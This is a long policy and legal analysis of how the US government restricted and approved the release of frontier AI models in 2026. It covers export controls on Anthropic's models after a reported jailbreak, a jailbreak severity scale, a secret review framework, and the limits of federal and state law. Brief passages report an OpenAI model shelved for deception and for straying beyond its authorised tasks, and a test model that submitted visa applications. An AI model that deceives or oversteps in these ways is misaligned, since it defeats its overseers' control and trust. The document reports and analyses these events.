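On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical tests the decision was based on, whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the ban lifted and who would decide.

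At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department (S&P Global, 2026).

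### The return and its terms

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington on the first weekend of the ban and met officials almost every day after that. The models came back in two steps.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable stayed off the market. For those four days, selected organisations could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable, which had more. That would be strange if the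 only problem were Fable's safeguards, but it makes sense if the aim is to control who has the capability.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July. Some web pages date the return to 18 June, but Anthropic's posts contradict them, and the House members' letter of 18 June refers to the model's "continued unavailability".

Fable returned with an additional classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

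The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, especially in routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but did not say how common they were. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an example from its own research, in which a request for recent literature on jailbreaks went to Opus. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was too pessimistic if Anthropic's figure is right, but the second seems to have come true.

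According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. Both judgements could be right, because safeguards may be the strongest in the industry and still be too weak for a model with Mythos's abilities. The government has not publicly explained its decision that way.

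DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. According to the letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, the department could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

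Anthropic described its side of the agreement in more detail:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will get early access to the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- When Anthropic finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify the government and let it test the new safeguards. It will also share its reports on threats before publishing them.
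- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a common, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years. The main change was that the company could now lose its licence-free status if it broke a promise. Anthropic called the proposed standard voluntary, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement by Lutnick that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". One would expect a licensing authority to use the word "approve", but four weeks earlier the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

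### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The dispute had been hard to resolve partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
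2. **Breadth**: how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
3. **Ease of weaponisation**: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero gets CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

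Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack would rate CJS-4, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

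Amazon's finding, which led to Fable's withdrawal, can be scored on the scale in the same way. Anthropic's comparison tests are direct evidence about capability gain. If other public models find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, the gain is zero, so scoring stops there and the finding is rated CJS-0.

If instead the officials were right and the technique gave access to all of Mythos's capabilities, its total score would be far above CJS-0. Capability gain would get the top score of 4, because the output would speed up even experts. Breadth would also be high, because the technique would work on many kinds of target. Ease of weaponisation would probably be lower, since Moussouris described a manual process with several steps. Discoverability would start near zero, the draft's score for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but would rise if details leaked.

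So the rating depends mostly on whether the technique would have worked on difficult flaws. The scale would have been useful on 12 June for identifying that as the question to test, but it can't be used to find the answer.

The scale also reflects the position of its main author, Anthropic, which had argued throughout that other models could do the same. The draft makes this point decisive. This is reasonable, because recalling one product achieves little if attackers can switch to another. But it also means that the same jailbreak will be rated less severe as other developers release more capable models with weak safeguards, even though the harm an attacker could do with it is unchanged.

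Resilient Cyber also objects that companies should not own the scale used to assess their models, and says an independent standards body would be more credible. Its second objection is that the draft ignores where a model is used, even though a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. This second objection matters less for a decision about general release, because a government has to consider every use at once.

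### How quickly the model went and came back

Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic shut the models down within hours of receiving it. The government did not have to seize anything or go to court first. Kessler told the House hearing that the Commerce Department could send such a letter without the formal agreement of other departments. Because Anthropic controlled the model, switching Fable off also cut off customers abroad, including, according to the MP Al Carns, hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain.

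The partial return came 14 days after the directive and the full return after 19. Commercial pressure probably shortened the ban, though the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic had been valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to avoid a long ban that would drive away paying customers and frighten investors. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later.

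The government also had commercial reasons to let the model return. Critics warned that foreign customers would conclude they should not depend on American AI, an argument Axios set out in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Five Democratic senators later reported in an August letter that shares in one Chinese AI developer under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the directive. Sen. Mark Warner's office published the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

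Officials never said that any of this had changed their minds. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, in The Next Web, describes the link between business pressure and the reversal as commentators' analysis. Other factors could explain the timing. Anthropic needed some days to build and test the new classifier, and the official who spoke to Axios on 12 June had expected the lockdown to last a few weeks anyway. The government also obtained a stricter product and promises about future models, so it did not simply give in.

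The threat of another ban remains. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order. In October Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that government action could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

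## Who decides when a new US model reaches the public?

Formally, the company that built the model decides. No federal statute requires AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, and President Trump's June 2026 order describes its review as voluntary. But in June and July, officials decided when the public could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It is harder to tell who has decided since then, because the government keeps its review procedure secret and developers don't have to say whether they went through it.

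### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It has a 30-day window, down from 90 days in a draft the White House abandoned on 21 May.

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things. One was the classified hacking test by which the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework, which the departments had to design together with developers. Under it, a company can:

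- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it
- choose those partners together with the government.

The text the White House published does not limit how long the partners then have exclusive access to the model, or specify who decides when that phase ends. Three weeks later, the public release of GPT-5.6 depended on that decision.

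The delay is supposed to give defenders time to repair their software. To help them, the order created a voluntary clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate. It coordinates the search for software flaws to avoid duplicate work, checks that the flaws are real, and decides which repairs are most urgent. The need for this became clear during Project Glasswing, when volunteer maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

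Funding for the clearinghouse was uncertain. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget. The briefing adds that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The clause that disclaims any licensing power covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who felt forced to seek approval could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

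*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interpreted the clause as rejecting an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it pointed out that the order creates what such a regulator would need most, a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that a compulsory permit system would have required authority from Congress, so the administration was disclaiming a power it did not have.

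A voluntary system has gaps. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the danger. It also pointed to a memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order. The memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA and the Defense Department may therefore use the models they help review, so early access is valuable to them even if a model turns out to be safe.

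### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the "bad news" that the company was launching a limited preview instead, at the government's request. About 20 partners got the most powerful version, Sol, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

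Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government about their participation. If it did no more than that, the company was still choosing its own customers. But Altman had reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Information first published the remark, and McNeal (2026) repeated it in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. That arrangement would be much closer to a permit, and it fits the order, which provides for the government and the developer to select partners together.

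In July CNBC reported that the White House was choosing who got access, and the White House denied that it approves releases. Both could be literally true, since choosing a model's early users is different from approving its launch, but the denial is hard to reconcile with how the preview ended. Axios, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had needed that permission and waited twelve days for it, which amounts to asking for approval in the ordinary sense.

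GPT-5.6 is the clearest case so far of a government delaying a new model, because Altman said publicly when and how OpenAI had meant to release it. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether a release was delayed or went as planned.

Officials restricted both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before the government had finished the system it was supposedly applying. The agencies had until 1 August, well after both restrictions, to set the threshold for a covered model and design the framework. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. In its view, even the administration did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

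Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the "voluntary" system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models within weeks. This fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but Fable 5 was withdrawn under export controls, which were never voluntary. The two cases are still connected, because OpenAI received its request two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor that refused one.

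### The unpublished framework

The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework on time. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

On 4 August more than ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, discussed the framework with the Office of the National Cyber Director at a closed meeting. The fullest account is 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai. Officials showed the details only to the companies in the room, and told them that the government would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the "completed" framework was.

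According to 高, the White House had also not given any one department or official full responsibility for dealing with AI companies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together, so a developer that satisfied one of them might still not have done enough. This happened to Anthropic in June, if it is true that officials tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before Lutnick restricted it.

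In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can prepare the right tests and allow time for the review in its launch schedule, but a newcomer can't and may not even know whether its model is covered. The framework spares open-weight developers the review for now, but they will have little warning if the government changes its mind.

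The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained so on 13 October, when Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, listed open questions about it for the legal site Lawfare. One was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters for Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested several of the strongest American models. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

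The tests themselves are secret for good reason, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something from some of the questions. But that doesn't justify hiding the rest of the review, and the order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. The White House could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing the tests.

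The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of what secrecy makes possible. Before an election, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the newest models and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but voters would have no way of finding out if it did.

### The releases since August

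Since the White House completed the framework, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has released Gemini 4. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The table shows who is known to have held each model back, with GPT-5.6 for comparison.

| Model | How it reached the public | Government review | Known reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview on 26 June, cleared for everyone by 8 July | Yes | Government request |
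| GPT-6 Astra | Limited launch on 3 September, paying users over the following days | Unclear | Pause in August over safety protocols |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved before its planned October release | Unclear | OpenAI's own decision |
| Fable 5.2 | Released on 9 November | Unclear | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in November | Unclear | None known |
| Gemini 4 | Released by early December | Unclear | None known |

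The launch of GPT-6 Astra slightly resembled that of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that "a limited set of organizations" would get the model first, followed by all paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days". The resemblance is weak evidence of a government request, since companies also stage launches for their own reasons and a few days would give defenders very little time to patch anything.

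*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was delayed by a pause about a month before its release, after it triggered safety protocols that were apparently OpenAI's own. The model then went on sale with a "Critical" rating for hacking, although officials had withdrawn the weaker Fable 5 in June. Officials may have examined Astra and been satisfied with its safeguards, or they may have chosen not to intervene. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for how much power the government is using.

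A lack of news about a review is weak evidence that none took place. The order allows for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and the government's 30 days can run while the developer is still doing its own tests. In that case, the review does not delay the release.

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised, among other things, to give the government early access to its most capable models, so it has a specific reason to submit them. Epoch AI reported in November that Fable 5.2 had set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks, so that promise may well have covered it. If so, the government probably saw the model before the public did. This is an inference from the agreement, and it doesn't show whether officials asked for any changes.

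It seems somewhat less likely that the government forced a long delay on any of these models. OpenAI announced the June request on the day it took effect, and if a company had to hold back another flagship product, its customers and investors would again ask why. But developers may also have learned from Anthropic's experience to settle disagreements quietly, and a request to postpone an unannounced launch would leave no public trace.

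### Delays that companies chose

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model from the public more completely than the government's request in June had. Hale (2026) reported the decision on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. A day earlier, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

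These reasons suggest that the choice was OpenAI's. A model can deceive its users without being a better hacker than its predecessor, and the order would not have let the NSA declare GPT-6.1 Astra "covered" because it was dishonest. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview was also its own, since it came nearly two months before the order.

OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a better model. A government review had delayed GPT-5.6 by less than two weeks. The comparison is rough because GPT-6.1 never came out, but it shows that a company's own standards can delay a release longer than a government review.

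In other cases it may be impossible to separate the two causes. A developer that expects officials to object may strengthen its safeguards or postpone a launch before anyone asks. The company would truthfully call this its own decision, although it would have acted differently without the threat. Kessler's remark in July that the Commerce Department had "tools" for companies that ignored the order gave developers a reason to act before being asked.

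### The Joint Commitment and the SI Force

The White House then turned to how companies supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the major AI companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

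The document's four points centre on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the document for that reason but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary standards to regulation.

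On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, to oversee the administration's work on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its leaders as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, is the chair. The choice of these two leaders suggests that the administration has not decided whether frontier AI is a security problem or a consumer product.

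The force's first "action" came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the force had adopted a charter and told AI companies to report such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" and was working to a 120-day deadline. Counted from mid-October, the 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

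The September pledges had no dates. In early December the force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

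These commitments remain voluntary and are easy to meet on paper. A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, and no date has been set for the auditor to finish. The board meeting is only an aim. None of the dated commitments requires a company to wait for the auditor's findings before releasing a model, or gives the government a say in the release.

They could still affect releases indirectly. If an auditor found that a company had broken its own standards, officials would have a documented reason to ask for a delay, which they lacked in June. Companies might also be more willing to accept a request based on an audit than one based on secret tests.

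In November, officials at the government's own AI testing centre were also asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which said the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had tested Fable 5's safeguards for the Commerce Department under its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June, the testers and the politicians apparently disagreed about how good those safeguards were. Testers may find it harder to deliver unwelcome findings if they report to the White House.

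### How accurate is "de facto licensing"?

Conner argues that the administration, without authority from Congress, has taken over deciding which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He made this case for the Center for American Progress in August and again in October, in a Lawfare article with the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is well to the right of Conner's think tank, had reached the same conclusion in June.

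The best evidence is about who gets a model early, because Altman reportedly described how officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers. Conner is also right about when the public got the two models of June and July. Fable 5 returned and GPT-5.6 launched widely only after officials agreed.

He is less convincing about standards. The NSA can set a threshold for which models the government wants to see, but that is not a standard a model must meet before it can go on sale. No such standard is public, and in June there may not have been one. A real licensing system has criteria, a deadline and usually some way to appeal. The present system has none of these that the public can see, so in this respect developers are worse off than licence applicants would be.

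In another respect, AI developers are freer than companies that need a licence for every product in a category and commit an offence if they sell without one. Nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 needed government approval before launch. The framework also excludes open-weight models, so a company that publishes its model's weights faces no review even if the model could pass the threshold.

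Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this more accurately when she told Yicai that the White House was running a "soft compliance system", in which a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. On this description, officials can veto a release when they are worried, and the developer decides the rest of the time. That fits both the June interventions and the apparently smoother autumn launches.

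Conner could reply that a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. If every developer now quietly submits its models and waits for approval, the autumn would have looked just as calm, and "licensing" would be the right word after all. Settling this requires knowing whether the developers of the autumn models waited for an answer before they launched. The companies and the White House already know, and publishing the framework would show everyone else whether developers were expected to wait. Bills in Congress would replace the framework with a formal approval process.

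## Does US law let the government block a model's release?

Congress has never given a federal agency the power to keep an AI model off the market because it is dangerous. The Commerce Department kept Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 by using its power over exports, relying on an interpretation of the law that its own earlier guidance contradicts. State laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish their safety plans. Several bills in Congress would create an explicit power to block a release, and one would require developers to get approval for every advanced model.

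### How the export power works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether a sale needs a licence.

BIS can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule.

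Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, but commentators at first had to guess its legal basis because the government had not published it. Just Security pointed to the power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it turned out that Lutnick had cited two other provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both identify them:

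- **Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50**, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The licence requirement covered sending the models out of the United States, transferring them between or within foreign countries, and deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States. It would last until BIS changed or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

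Neither provision fits a worldwide ban well. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, yet the letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that. The emerging technology provision has its own procedure. In the June letter from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, the four House members asked Lutnick whether he had completed the interagency and public notice process that they said the statute requires. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler answered that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global reported. Kessler may be right about the military intelligence rule, under which BIS simply informs a company. If the House members read the statute correctly, he is wrong about the emerging technology provision.

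### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lutnick's letter depended on treating use of a model over the internet as an export. But when someone in Paris asks Fable a question, only the answer is sent abroad, not the model.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry rely on them.

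The deemed export rule has the same weakness. It applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users never see the model's weights or design, but Anthropic engineers who work directly with the weights do, so the department had a much better case for restricting the company's foreign staff than its foreign customers.

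The department could reply that access lets people copy the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. With effort, engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release. This seems right for nearly all of Fable's users, who had no plan to train a rival model.

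The Harvard essay discusses another theory, suggested by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The answer has clearly been released, because the user has received it. But this theory supports controlling particular answers, not banning the whole model. Lutnick's letter named the two models but no controlled item that they would help to build.

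Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims. If the bill passes, it will remove the biggest weakness in the department's argument.

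The government has other routes, but each has a problem. BIS could add AI models to its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration had planned a category for model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing temporary category to publish technical thresholds, so that developers would at least know whether the controls apply to them. The Treasury's sanctions power is broader and already covers some cloud services for Russia, but the underlying statute bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include Fable's answers.

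Under the law as it stood in June, Anthropic would have had a good chance of defeating the licence requirement for its foreign customers. Lutnick's withdrawal of the requirement did not settle whether it was lawful, because the department did not give up the legal theory behind it. The 30 June letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" but still referred to exports and deemed exports.

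### Why Americans lost access, and whether they had to

Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not "foreign persons" under the regulations, so Anthropic could legally have kept serving them if it had been able to tell them apart from other users.

Asking for a passport at login would not be enough to tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, points out that businesses build models into their own software. A request may come from a sales tool or an autonomous agent, and Anthropic never sees the person behind it. An American company with one foreign engineer would have to make sure that none of its systems passed that engineer's requests to Fable. Criminal penalties were possible from the first evening, so switching the model off was the safe choice.

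A developer with more time could check users' identity documents, as banks routinely do, and require its business customers to do the same. If it succeeded in limiting a model to citizens and permanent residents inside the United States, there would be no export for BIS to license.

A developer that released its model only in the United States would give up all its foreign sales. Its foreign employees would need a licence to work on the model, which would hurt any leading AI company. An American customer travelling abroad on business might be a problem too, because the letter covered sending the model out of the country in any manner. Few companies would accept all these limits, so the export power gives the government a strong bargaining tool. But a company that did accept them could keep selling at home, and the export power would not stop an American from using the model to attack an American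 hospital.

### Free speech and the courts

A developer could also argue that blocking a model violates the First Amendment. The model's answers are words and code, and American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance. Some judges accepted a similar argument about encryption code in the 1990s. The government would reply that it is controlling what the model does, such as breaking into a network, rather than the ideas it expresses.

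The developer's argument is stronger against a ban on a whole model than against a rule aimed at hacking, because the ban also stops the model from explaining history or helping with an essay. The argument is weakest for an agent that carries out an attack itself. A government that wanted its order to survive in court would therefore block particular capabilities and leave the rest of the model on sale.

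The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public, an exception that reflects free speech concerns. The Harvard essay presents this as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the restrictions. The argument seems weak for Fable, because many people could use the model but nobody outside the company could copy it. The exception fits open-weight models much better.

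A ban of two or three weeks will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful. The grounds for a challenge are also limited, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Challengers can mainly argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond the statute and that Fable's output was protected informational material. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before any court had tested these arguments.

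In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split over the designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

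These rulings concern government purchasing, so they don't decide whether officials may keep a model from the public, but they suggest which arguments judges will listen to. The appeals court was reluctant to question the government's judgment about a security risk, while the California court was willing to examine its motive. A developer that believed officials had singled it out would probably do better to collect evidence of retaliation than to argue that its model was safe. Anthropic would have had some evidence of retaliation in June, because the directive came four months after the Pentagon's designation and applied to no other company.

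### What the states can do

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says states have converged on an approach centered on developers publishing a safety framework.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and it must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This gives the state some influence over releases, because a company breaks the law if it releases a model that its framework rules out as too risky. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes its reasons.

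New York came closer to giving the state power to block a release. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to hold back unreasonably risky models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. That would have let the attorney general argue in court that a particular release was illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed this duty and brought the act close to California's law. The Illinois law is the newest and appears to follow the same disclosure model. None of the three laws sets up an office that approves models before release.

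Even these laws may not last. The Great American AI Act, a federal bill drafted in June, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years while offering only voluntary federal testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the bill could override all three frontier laws.

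### The bills in Congress

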